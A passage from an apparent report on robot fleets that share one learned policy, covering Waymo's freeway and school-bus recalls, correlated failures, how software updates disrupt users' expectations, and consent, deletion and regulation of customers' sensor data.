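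Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered the same closure on November 5. Waymo did not specify whether the seven cars in May had also entered a single closure. If one car mishandles a cone layout, the next car running the same policy probably will too, because the cones are still there and the policy hasn't been updated with data from the first car.

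Warning the rest of the fleet quickly is especially valuable against correlated faults. Suppose 100 cars pass each of 100 lane closures, and 1% of all these passes end with a car in the closed lane. If each car has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, no more than one or two cars enter the closed lane at most closures. If instead one closure has a layout that every car misreads, all 100 mistakes happen there. If the operator reroutes traffic away from a closure as soon as one car has entered the closed lane, the independent mistakes fall only from 100 to about 63, because they are spread over many closures. The shared mistake stops after the first car, plus any that arrive before the operator reacts. Waymo's spring changes included better identification of planned construction zones, but a map of planned work won't include a lane that a crew closed an hour ago.

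A different kind of incident followed on November 6, when a Waymo car tried to get around California Highway Patrol vehicles slowing traffic on Highway 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department called the cars an imminent hazard and pointed out that they had again entered construction zones after the restrictions and corrections of May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo responded that the US 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

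Waymo then filed two recalls on the same day. Rivers (2026) wrote in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they apparently covered its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One, over closed freeway lanes, lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo has no final remedy for this fault yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

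The recalls cover both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. Newer hardware gives little protection if the weakness is in software or training data that both generations share. The autumn incidents show that installing an update on every car does not prove the problem is fixed. The June update may still have helped, but nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it.

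### The San Francisco power cut

Robots can also fail together because they depend on the same outside service. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The outage caused a spike in these requests, the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

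Such a queue can grow quickly. In an invented example, forty remote workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 80 requests a minute. On a normal day the fleet sends 20 a minute, and waits last seconds. If an outage raises this to 200, the backlog grows by 120 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has to wait 15 minutes for an answer, which is long enough to block a street.

Asking for help when unsure is sensible for one car, and tests on a single car would have shown a short stop, a quick answer and a safe crossing. The failure appears only when many cars ask at once, so the operator has to test the remote help service under fleet-wide load as well as testing the policy. More training on unlit traffic signals could reduce the number of requests, but the cars would also need a way to clear the intersection without an answer.

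Other fleets have similar dependencies. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* received movement commands from cloud servers, so a broken network link could have halted them all, even if the policy worked well. Maps, positioning signals, charging stations and security certificates can create the same problem.

### When one policy is better than many drivers

When vehicles share a policy, one fix can also correct all of them. Waymo took 12 days to send the school-bus fix to 3,067 vehicles, faster than any school district could correct thousands of human drivers. It fixed an earlier fault, in which cars could hit gates and chains, on all 1,212 affected vehicles by December 26, 2024, more than four months before it reported the recall to NHTSA.

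Some of these updates limit where a fleet operates instead of improving how it drives. In a 2026 recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated the maps in 3,791 vehicles by April 20 while it worked on a lasting remedy, according to NHTSA. Such updates are still useful because an operator can keep every car off flooded roads within days, even if nobody yet knows how to make the policy handle them.

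Human drivers may make mistakes much more often than autonomous vehicles. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeated alongside the two new recalls. Correlation does not change the average number of failures. If every failure does the same harm, a fleet that fails half as often does half the harm, even if its failures are clustered.

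The argument changes when failures make each other worse. One stalled car is a nuisance, but fifty can block a fire engine. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures in a day. In the fleet of 3,000, independent failures then cause an average of 12 units of harm a day, and failures with a correlation of 0.01 cause about 102. Halving the correlated fleet's failure rate reduces its harm only to about 49, still about four times that of the independent fleet. The square is an arbitrary choice, but it shows that the disagreement depends on how harm adds up. When cars pass stopped school buses, the average failure rate matters most because each incident is a separate danger. The worst day matters more when failures block streets or stop every arm in a warehouse.

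Human errors are not fully independent either, since ice, fog or a badly placed sign can mislead many drivers at once. In the January event in Austin, only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus was a Waymo. Four ordinary passenger vehicles went by after the Waymo had stopped, and another followed it past the bus. Some of those drivers may have copied the vehicle in front. But whatever misled them affected only that street, while a fault in a shared policy can appear in several cities during the same week.

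### Would a mixed fleet be safer?

Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* when many machines or organizations rely on the same model. The term comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. An operator can reduce dependence on a single model by running different policies on different robots.

If the 3,000 robots ran two policies that failed independently, the standard deviation would fall from 9.6 to 6.9. With ten such policies it would fall to 3.5, but the average would stay at 3. Using more policies tends to reduce how many robots fail at once, but does not by itself make failures rarer. For example, if each new policy has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault, a fleet running one policy has a 10% chance that every robot has the fault. With two independent policies, the chance that every robot has a fault falls to 1%, but the chance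 that at least some do rises to 19%.

Unrelated policies are hard to make. Yan and colleagues' two image classifiers, which differed only in their random starting weights, were each wrong on 21.7% of the images and disagreed on 10.4%. If those disagreements split evenly, both were wrong on 16.5% of the images, compared with 4.7% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors would then be about 0.69. If the correlation between robots running different policies were 0.69 times that between robots running the same policy, splitting the fleet evenly between two policies would reduce the standard deviation only from 9.6 to 8.9.

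Systems with different designs can still make the same mistakes. In *FailBench*, 11 of the 13 success detectors misjudged the same 59 attempts. Two policies trained on the same field data will share its gaps in rare events and its wrong labels. An operator who wants policies that fail differently would therefore have to vary the data and sensors as well as the network, and give up some of the benefit of pooling data.

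Buying robots from different makers may not prevent correlated failures if the makers use the same model supplier. Physical Intelligence's models, for instance, run both Ultra's packing robots and Weave's laundry robots. Neither company's own tests would show how often both kinds of robot fail together.

Keeping some robots on the previous version is cheaper than developing a second policy. It would have limited the school-bus regression to part of Waymo's fleet, but it would have helped much less with the construction-zone fault, which affected software going back four years. Old versions also keep faults that newer ones have fixed, and each version in service needs its own monitoring and security patches. Running two versions is reasonable during a rollout, but running ten permanently would be difficult to justify unless a simultaneous failure would be exceptionally damaging.

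### Separate safety layers and limits on each site

A *safety layer* is separate software or hardware that can override the policy, such as a force limit on an arm or an emergency brake on a car. If the policy makes a dangerous mistake in one episode in 1,000 and the layer misses one dangerous mistake in 100, a mistake goes uncaught in one episode in 100,000, provided the two fail independently. If the layer misses half of the policy's mistakes because both rely on the same camera, the rate is one in 2,000.

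A rule that a car must stay put while a school bus has its stop arm out would have prevented the behavior in Waymo's 2025 recall, and Waymo's remedy prioritized waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. In the January event, however, the car had sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The rule would have worked there only if the car could reliably detect the signals on its own and the rule could override the assistant's answer. Waymo also said in the recall filing that the systems for detecting pedestrians and avoiding collisions, which can limit the harm from such a mistake without preventing it, kept working while its cars passed the buses.

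Adding protective layers can introduce new faults. Waymo's school-bus recall and its June construction-zone recall both involved a protective feature that took priority at the wrong moment. Around school buses, the software prioritized not blocking the bus. On freeways, it could steer away from another hazard and into a construction zone. Every layer therefore needs testing with the policy and the other layers, and again after each update. A shared layer can also fail across the whole fleet, as when Tesla's cars braked without reason after the October 2021 update. Simple physical limits on force or speed are the least likely to share the policy's errors, but they can't identify a closed lane.

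Operators can also limit how many robots work at one site, which reduces the effect of local causes of failure such as confusing cones or a slippery floor. Suppose failures have a correlation of 0.3 within a site and zero between sites. The standard deviation for the fleet of 3,000 is then 5.4 failures a day with 30 robots at each site, and 3.3 with ten. The limit does not protect against an update that breaks every robot at once, and it is expensive for a warehouse that needs 30 arms.

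A limit that changes with conditions would restrict the fleet less than a fixed one. After one car enters a closed lane or waits too long for remote help, the operator could keep other cars away from that spot until someone has reviewed the recording. The same rule could cap the number of cars waiting for help in one neighborhood and route the rest around it. The rule would have to work without the remote service it is meant to protect, since an overloaded service can't reroute the next car.

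## What updates do to users' expectations of a robot

People around a robot help prevent accidents, and they do this best when they know where it tends to fail. A porter who has twice seen a hospital robot scrape the elevator doors will walk ahead and hold them open. Psychologists call a belief like this, about what a machine will do and where it fails, a *mental model*. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), teams of people and AI tend to perform better when the people have a more accurate mental model of the AI. An update can suddenly make a person's mental model of a robot inaccurate.

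### How a better robot can make a worse team

Suppose the hospital robot makes 1,000 trips a month and 50 go wrong, 45 of them at the elevator. Staff watch the robot there and catch 90% of its mistakes, but elsewhere they catch only 10%, so 9 mistakes a month go uncaught. An update then cuts the total to 30, with 5 at the elevator and 25 on a ramp that was not a problem before. Until staff learn to watch the ramp, 23 mistakes a month go uncaught, even though the robot makes 40% fewer mistakes overall.

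Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect on people in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and in the workshop paper that introduced the compatibility score. They hired online workers to sort objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI adviser called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's advice or give up the reward to get the correct answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and declining advice earned nothing. The correct answers were random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, because its errors followed a pattern such as "blue squares".

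Marvin started out 80% accurate, so a worker who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A worker who knew its pattern of errors perfectly would earn 3.2 cents per object. Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the pattern stayed the same. For another, it shrank, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, which added no new errors. For a third, it changed so that Marvin made mistakes it had not made before.

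The third group scored lower than workers whose Marvin never changed, despite having a more accurate adviser. Updates without new errors raised scores. The new errors lowered scores so much because a mistake where the worker trusts Marvin costs 20 cents (the 16-cent penalty plus the 4 cents a correct answer would have earned), as much as five extra correct answers earn. One such mistake per 100 objects therefore cancels the benefit of a five-point rise in accuracy.

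Bansal and colleagues chose the high penalty to imitate high-stakes work. If a wrong acceptance cost only 4 cents, a new error would cancel just two extra correct answers. The effect should therefore be weaker for a robot that folds towels than for one that carries medicine. The workers' scores also stabilized again after the update, but the game told them after every decision whether it had paid off, and a porter doesn't get that feedback. Workers learned simple, consistent patterns of error more easily, so a robot that always fails with glass may be easier to supervise than one that fails less often but unpredictably.

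Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with a robot. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) still relies on it to claim that updates cause sharp, temporary drops in team performance.

### Noticing that something has changed

Marvin's users could see from their scores that something was different. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, studied unannounced updates. They asked 252 people to use face-recognition software to look for matches to old photographs. Each person did eight searches, and the software switched at random between a 2017 model and a much better one from 2021. The old model returned an average of 378 results per search, and the new one returned 20.

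When participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search, they were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They reported a change in 57% of the searches where the model had changed and 62% of those where it hadn't. Most searches used a new photograph, so people had to distinguish a change in the software from a change in the task, which is also difficult for someone watching a robot in a busy kitchen.

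The better model barely helped them. The software's recall, the share of true matches it found, rose from 54% to 76%, but the share of available matches that people identified rose only from 56% to 63%, and their precision stayed at about 81%. Mohanty and colleagues did not give participants time to learn either model's weaknesses, so the study does not test the Bansal result. But users who don't notice an update have no reason to start relearning a model's weaknesses.

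Even users who know about an update may be unable to understand how or why it changed the system's behavior, a problem Hatherley calls *update opacity*. In one example, a doctor enters the same symptoms before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may be wrong, and the doctor has no way to question either version.

### How drivers respond when their car changes

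Drivers who use assistance features have more experience with such updates than almost anyone else. Dikmen surveyed Tesla drivers and found that most checked several sources of information after a software update, but not the owner's manual. Their trust in the features grew as they used them more.

Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving between March and July 2024. One said they had to start building trust again after each update and relearn what the car could and could not do. Another had noticed the car braking for no reason less often than before. Several used the system only where they expected it to do well, such as on highways or on one familiar stretch of road. An unexpected maneuver made one driver more alert, while another driver admitted falling asleep for a few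 seconds on the highway.

The 17 participants were enthusiasts recruited through social media and personal referrals, and 15 of them used the system at least 90% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues stopped recruiting partly because, with new software releases, participants would have been describing different versions of the car. Frequent updates therefore make users' expectations harder to study as well as to maintain.

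One driver described intersections where the car behaved the same way 98 times out of 100 and then did something different "out of the blue". A person who passes such an intersection once a day has a 43% chance of seeing the odd behavior within four weeks. If the software changes every four weeks, most such drivers will get a new version before they discover that weakness in the old one.

Kim (2024), in the University of Iowa dissertation *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, examined what helps drivers understand a changed system. Drivers understood it better when its features matched the previous system, and had difficulty when features contradicted it. Drivers who tried a system that shared control of the car understood it better but were not necessarily more confident. Trying a collision-warning system raised drivers' confidence but not their understanding.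 This second result is more worrying, because a confident driver is less likely to look anything up.

An update can also change what users have to do. After Tesla's recall update of December 2023, Quartz reported one driver's complaint that Autopilot had become "a constant nag" and gave an alert for a brief look at the side mirror. Tesla had deliberately changed how the car supervises drivers, and nobody has linked that change to training on fleet data.

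### Evidence from other robots

No published study appears to have followed people in a home, hospital or warehouse through an update to a robot's policy. The closest experiments concern failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction-style tasks. After one failure, 90% were willing to give it the task again, but after two only 63% were. If an update introduces a new failure, users may give up on the robot before they learn to work around it.

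*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compared ways of responding to a robot's failure and found that a long explanation was best at restoring trust that was already low, while denying the failure was best at preventing a loss of trust. An operator that measured only trust might therefore conclude that its robots should deny their mistakes. But safety depends on whether people trust the robot in the situations it handles well and watch it in the others, which a trust rating alone does not measure.

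### When everyone's experience goes out of date together

When robots share a policy, what people learn about one robot applies to all of them. Some of the drivers Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed had learned about awkward merges and needless braking from other owners' videos before experiencing either problem themselves. Such videos would be much less useful if each robot learned alone. But old videos stay online after a fleet-wide update and may describe weaknesses that no car still has.

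The same happens to knowledge inside organizations. A warehouse trainer's slides, a nurse's tips to a new colleague and a fire department's procedure for moving a stalled robotaxi all describe the version in use at the time. If one experienced worker leaves, the others can still help a newcomer, but when the whole fleet changes, all the experienced workers are out of date. They may even be worse off than the newcomer, because they have old habits to unlearn. This is especially hard for emergency crews, who may encounter a driverless car only a few times a year, perhaps running a different version each time.

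After a fleet-wide update, users lose the easiest way to check whether a robot's behavior has changed, which is to compare it with a robot that wasn't updated. A worker who thinks the robot now passes closer than it used to has to rely on memory, and the photo-search experiment suggests that memory is unreliable even from one search to the next.

Hatherley distinguishes changes in one system over time from differences between copies of it at different sites. Users can encounter both during a staged rollout, when some robots stay on the old version and two that look identical may behave differently on the same ward. Updating a whole site at once spares most staff this confusion, and showing the version number on each robot would help people who move between sites.

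An advantage of a shared policy is that when one user discovers a new weakness after an update, their warning applies to every robot on that version. This helps other users only if there is somewhere to report the weakness and the operator passes the warning on.

### Which remedies have been tried on people

Release notes are the most common remedy, and their value depends on how specific they are. When Tesla released beta 9, an early version of its Full Self-Driving software, Elon Musk warned of "unknown issues" and told drivers to "please be paranoid", as Consumer Reports noted. The warning was honest, but it didn't tell drivers which situations to watch for. A note saying that the car now hesitates more at unmarked intersections would be more useful. Operators can often write such a note because their tests before release show which cases have become worse.

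In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) compared notifying users of an update with demonstrating it to them. In each of five rounds, the 280 participants corrected a simple simulated agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava, then received an updated version. One group read only that the agent had been updated. The others watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep.

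People's ability to judge an update depended heavily on which demonstration they saw. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw both versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. People who saw a board picked to show the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Both groups knew that updates could make the agent worse. They were also about equally satisfied with their demonstrations, so asking customers whether they liked a demonstration would not have shown which kind helped people choose correctly.

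The group that read only the notice ended up with the weakest agents. But Solomon and colleagues gave that group no way to refuse an update, so the result does not isolate the effect of the notice. The study also took place in a small grid world, where both versions could run from the same starting point. A robot maker could offer a similar comparison with a short video of the old and new policies in the situations where they differ most.

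Driving research offers some support for short retraining. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* followed drivers through four simulator sessions and found that their understanding of adaptive cruise control improved with exposure. AAA (2022), the American motoring organization, argued that drivers need adequate training to use such systems effectively. Both sources concern learning a system rather than relearning one after an update.

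Toyota and the University of Iowa ran two simulator studies of updates, one without driver education and one with it. StatePoint's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, a promotional article about the project, reports that education is not always needed for features that act without the driver, such as automatic emergency braking. For other features, drivers may need to learn what the system does and what they are still responsible for. The article gives no figures for how much the education helped.

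Retraining also has to be worth people's time. Ten minutes a month for 500 hospital staff adds up to 1,000 hours a year. It would make sense to retrain staff only for changes that affect what they must do, and to combine several small changes into one release.

Warning users at the moment a robot's behavior changes would reach them when they need it, but none of these studies tested such a warning. The robot could run the old policy in the background and signal when the old and new policies select clearly different movements. The hard part is deciding which differences to signal. Even near-identical networks often give different outputs, as Yan and colleagues' image classifiers did, and users would soon ignore a robot that signaled every difference.

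Fixed personal settings, such as a maximum speed near a child's bed or a preferred height for handing over a cup, are also untested as a way to keep a robot predictable across updates. They would keep the most important behavior constant if separate code enforced them. If a setting is only an input to the policy, the robot may move at a different speed on the same "slow" setting after the network is retrained.

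Some evidence suggests that people value the option to keep an old version. In a second study by Mohanty and colleagues, ten regular users of a photo-identification site could switch between the old and new face-recognition models for two weeks. For the 100 photographs they investigated, they preferred the new model 54 times, the old one 27 times and both together 19 times. But they developed conflicting theories about how the models worked, and one thought the old model was slower, although the two took equally long. Their preferences don't show which version served them better. Delaying a robot's update gives users time to hear about other people's experience with it, but also leaves them with faults the update would have fixed.

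The remaining option is to change the update instead of the user, by adding a penalty in training for errors that the old version did not make. Bansal and colleagues tried this on data about criminal reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, and found that they could often avoid some new errors with little loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain point, avoiding more of them made the model noticeably less accurate.

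The people in the experiment never used a model trained this way, because the researchers wrote Marvin's error patterns by hand. The researchers showed separately that people benefit from updates without new errors and that training can reduce such errors. Nobody has yet shown that a robot policy trained with the penalty is easier to work with.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted the penalty to each user's own cases, again using datasets rather than live users. One version improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by 71.9% for one group of records and worsened it by 20.7% for another. A fleet with one shared policy could not be adjusted for each user, but its operator could give extra weight to situations in which most people have stopped watching, if it could identify them. Intervention records could help, because if people used to take over in a certain place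 and no longer do, they have probably learned to trust the robot there.

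## Consent and control over customers' sensor data

The recordings that improve a fleet's policy can also show who lives in a home and when nobody is there. Companies need some customer data to run the service. A robotaxi needs its rider's pickup location, and a remote operator has to see the laundry to help a robot fold it. Keeping the operator's video to train a policy for every customer's robot is a separate use, and a customer might well agree to the remote help but refuse the training.

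### What customers can refuse

Four products give customers very different amounts of choice. The terms below come from Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the privacy terms that Waymo (2026) updated in August, and answers from the robot maker 1X quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025). The terms for Ecovacs vacuums come from Schneier's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024) and CHOICE's *What your robot vacuum knows about you*.

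| Product | Recordings used for training by default | How to refuse | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla car | No | Leave data sharing off | As long as the purpose requires |
| Waymo ride | Yes | No separate opt-out listed | As long as "reasonably necessary" |
| 1X NEO home robot | Yes | Opt out | No fixed period published |
| Ecovacs vacuum | The terms allow it | Decline requests to share a picture | Possibly even after the customer deletes them |

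Tesla's cars upload one kind of video without asking the owner, a clip of up to 30 seconds sent after a crash or an airbag deployment. Tesla links this clip to the vehicle's identification number. The company needs the owner's consent to collect training clips, which have the same time limit, and to collect cabin video and sound recordings for improving features. Tesla makes the owner responsible for getting passengers' consent to the sound recordings. The Mozilla Foundation, which reviews products' privacy terms, could not establish how clearly Tesla presents these choices, and Tesla did not answer its questions.

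A Tesla owner loses little by refusing to share training clips. To stop all data collection, however, the owner has to ask Tesla to deactivate the car's connectivity, which also ends over-the-air updates. Tesla warns that the car may then suffer "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability".

Waymo records video inside its cars during trips, and riders can be sure of avoiding the cabin camera only by not riding. It records cabin audio only when a rider is on a call with support or has turned on the microphones. In 2025, a leaked draft of an app page included an opt-out from AI training. Waymo told Gizmodo that the feature was still in development and that the company used the data for purposes such as training safety models and finding lost items. Riders can already opt out of data sharing for advertising, but according to Waymo's *Do not sell or share my data*, the choice applies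 to only one app on one device.

1X's NEO robot has two cameras and four microphones. For chores it doesn't know, a 1X employee can supervise it remotely at scheduled times, according to 1X's *NEO*. Owners can choose those times, mark rooms as off limits and have people blurred, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. 1X's chief executive said people would initially do most of the robot's work remotely, The Jerusalem Post reported, so a customer who refuses remote help may get little use from it at first.

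1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the company's website and does not mention video, sound or home maps from its household robot, NEO. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), buyers nevertheless declare that they consent to this policy. They see the terms of sale only when 1X invites them to complete the purchase. 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

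An Ecovacs vacuum that cannot identify an object asks the owner for permission to share the picture. If the company's own software also fails to identify the object, employees of affiliates in China may look at the picture. Ecovacs' wider terms allow the company to collect home maps, voice recordings, photos and video for research.

Business customers sometimes get more control. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* requires users of one version of its walking robot to send performance data, while customers with the Enterprise version can switch this off. Neither version sends images or sound without a deliberate action by the customer.

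### Leaked pictures, shared clips and sold driving records

In 2020, at least 15 sensitive images from test versions of the Roomba vacuum ended up in contractors' private Facebook groups, as MIT Technology Review revealed in 2022. According to Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me?*, the images included a woman on a toilet and young children. The robots carried labels saying they were recording video, but some testers felt they had not agreed to this use of their images. The testers had signed different terms from ordinary customers, so the leak does not show what Roombas on sale were sending.

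Roomba's maker, iRobot, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 with a plan for Picea, its Chinese manufacturer, to take it over. Such a takeover can put customers' data under the control of a company they never chose. Waymo and 1X reserve the right to transfer personal data in a merger or sale.

In April 2023, former Tesla employees told Reuters that staff had shared customers' videos on internal messaging systems between 2019 and 2022. One video showed a naked man approaching a car. Several former employees also said their software could show where a recording was made. TFLcar reported that an owner sued within days of the Reuters report. Tesla promised in its notice at the time, and still does, that training clips are anonymous, but a clip filmed in someone's driveway can identify them even without a name.

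In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors (GM) of collecting and selling precise location and driving behavior data from millions of vehicles without proper consent. The case concerned the sale of this data, not its use to train a policy. Insurers can use such data to set prices. The FTC also alleged that GM used a misleading process to enroll customers in its OnStar connected-car service and its Smart Driver feature.

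The FTC finalized a settlement with GM in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give drivers' data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for insurers and lenders. For 20 years, it must get express consent before collecting, using or sharing connected-car data, with some exceptions such as emergencies. It must also let US customers request copies of their data and have it deleted. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) says this consent must be separate from general terms of service. The firm's list of covered data includes late-night driving and radio listening but not camera video.

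The consent rule covers use as well as sale, so it could apply if GM trained a policy on these records. It does not bind other car makers. Axios' *Tesla ranks poorly on protecting customers' data, report finds* (2023) reported that 84% of the 25 car brands Mozilla studied shared or sold personal data.

### Customers' rights in Europe and the United States

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. In its European terms, Waymo relies on its contract with the rider when it uses data to provide the trip. When it uses data to test and improve its cars, it relies mainly on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the interests of the people recorded, who can object. Where the law requires consent, Waymo asks for it, and riders can withdraw it.

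The GDPR also allows companies to use data only for purposes compatible with the one they collected it for. If 1X collected video to free a robot stuck under a bed, for example, it could not assume that it was allowed to train on the video too. Separate EU rules generally require consent before a company reads data stored on a customer's device, unless it needs the data for a service the customer asked for.

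Passersby also have rights, but may find them hard to use. In the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, people can ask Waymo to give them access to footage from its outside cameras or to erase it. They have to give a precise time and place, which someone who never noticed the car cannot do. Those who request access receive about 30 seconds of blurred video.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. Users can also have the data sent to another company, such as an independent repair shop. These rights don't extend to a policy trained on the data. The Act also covers non-personal data, which a manufacturer can use only under a contract with the user. A manufacturer that anonymizes its recordings therefore still needs that contract to use them.

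In its *Data Provision Disclosure*, Tesla offers the data in machine-readable form, in real time where feasible, but may require confidentiality agreements to protect trade secrets. Tesla also bars recipients from using the data to develop products or services that compete with its own. The Act's ban covers competing products but not competing services.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices case by case, and customers' other rights depend largely on where they live. About 20 states had general privacy laws by April 2025, according to TechRadar. Under such laws, Waymo lists rights to see, correct and delete personal data and to refuse its sale or its use for targeted advertising. None of these rights allows a rider to opt out of Waymo's own use of the data for training. Some states also have stricter rules for certain kinds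 of data. Sony could not sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognizes faces, in Illinois because of the state's biometric privacy law.

### Withdrawing after the policy has been trained

Suppose a customer withdraws a year after their robot's recordings went into a shared policy. The company can delete the recordings, but the policy's weights still reflect them. If $D$ is all the training data, $D_u$ the customer's share and $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure, complete removal would require a policy

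$$\theta' \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_u),$$

meaning one that training could equally well have produced without the customer's recordings. The direct way to get such a policy is to retrain without them. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer interviewed by TechRadar, called it "virtually impossible to completely unwind" training on a person's sensitive data.

The cost of removing a customer's data from a model depends on how the company trains it. If 0.5% of 100,000 households withdrew each month, retraining after every request would mean about 17 training runs a day. Handling all the requests at the next scheduled release would be far cheaper. RECAP restarts from the original pretrained model each round, so a company using it could leave deleted recordings out of the next round. With a policy that trains continuously, the company would have to go back to a copy saved before the customer's data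 arrived. If the data went into pretraining, as Weave's did at Physical Intelligence, the company would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage.

Another approach is to divide customers into groups and train a separate model on each group's data. If a customer withdraws, only that group's model has to be retrained, but each model learns from less experience. Splitting the 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* into 12 groups would leave eight robots per model. In that study, training with only eight robots made the policy worse at phone packaging. Combining the models might recover some of the loss.

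*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the trained weights to weaken the influence of particular recordings, without retraining the policy. It takes less computation than retraining but is hard to verify, because the most reliable check is to compare the result with a policy retrained without those recordings. Even retraining may leave traces of a withdrawn customer's data, because other customers' recordings can carry its influence, as they did in Pathak and Krishna's simulation.

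Anonymizing data can make it harder for customers to withdraw consent. If Tesla cannot link a training clip to a car, it cannot find the clip when the owner asks for its deletion. One solution is for the car to keep a random code for each clip, which the owner could later submit without giving a name. The company would have to keep the code attached to the clip through copying and labeling. It would also have to replace old policies trained on the clip, including those on offline robots and spare copies kept for rollback.

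Regulators have sometimes targeted models trained on personal data as well as the recordings themselves. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators can order the deletion of unlawfully developed models. But under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful, so a customer who agreed to training and later changed their mind has a weaker case than one who never agreed.

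### Keeping data at home, blurring it or bargaining over it

Processing recordings on the device avoids many of these problems. The vacuum maker Roborock claims in its *Trust Center* (2026) that its robots recognize obstacles without sending images to the cloud and that it trains this feature only on simulated homes. This may be enough for avoiding obstacles, but a humanoid that loads dishwashers has much more to learn, and engineers cannot study its failures without seeing the recordings. Federated learning would keep the recordings at home and send back only model updates, though these can also leak information.

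1X and Ecovacs offer blurring. It hides faces from remote operators, but a family photograph or a distinctive room can still identify a household. Software has to find each person before it can blur them. If it independently misses a person in one frame in 1,000, a 30-second clip at 36 frames per second has a 66% chance of containing at least one unblurred frame. Blurring can also remove information that a robot needs, such as where someone is looking when it hands them a hot drink. If the company blurs the video only after uploading it, the unblurred version has already left the home.

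The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl argue that companies should pay people for data that train AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that the payments would be small and that poorer people would face the most pressure to give up their privacy. If a company divided $10 million a year among 100,000 households, each would receive $100, less than 2% of the cost of a year's NEO subscription at $499 a month. Paying more for recordings of rare events would reward useful data, but it would also give customers a reason to stage those events.

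Lanier and Weyl also want people to bargain over their data in groups, because a company can easily do without any one household's data. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed *data trusts*, in which trustees with a legal duty to the members decide who may use the members' data and for what. Members may disagree. One household might share kitchen video in exchange for a lower subscription fee, while another would share only a floor plan. Visitors and passersby would have no vote unless the trust gave them one.

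The EU Data Act could help a data trust get started because it lets owners have their data sent to one. But the trust would receive only a copy, and it couldn't control what the manufacturer does with the original. To gain leverage, members would have to stop sharing their data as a group. Tesla owners could do that from the car's touchscreen, but Waymo riders would have to stop using the service.

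## Rules for changing machines after they are sold or deployed

Data protection law governs the recordings used to train a shared policy, but the trained policy falls under product-safety law, which mostly assumes that a machine stays as its maker built it. An inspector examines one version of a car or robot, and the approval then covers every identical copy. If a company retrains its fleet once a month, the inspector will have examined only the first of about 120 versions that a robot runs over ten years.

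Lawmakers can regulate changes to deployed machines by requiring approval for each major change, approving a plan of permitted changes before the first sale, or letting companies release updates freely and acting when a defect appears. Most laws combine these approaches.

### Approving each major change to a vehicle

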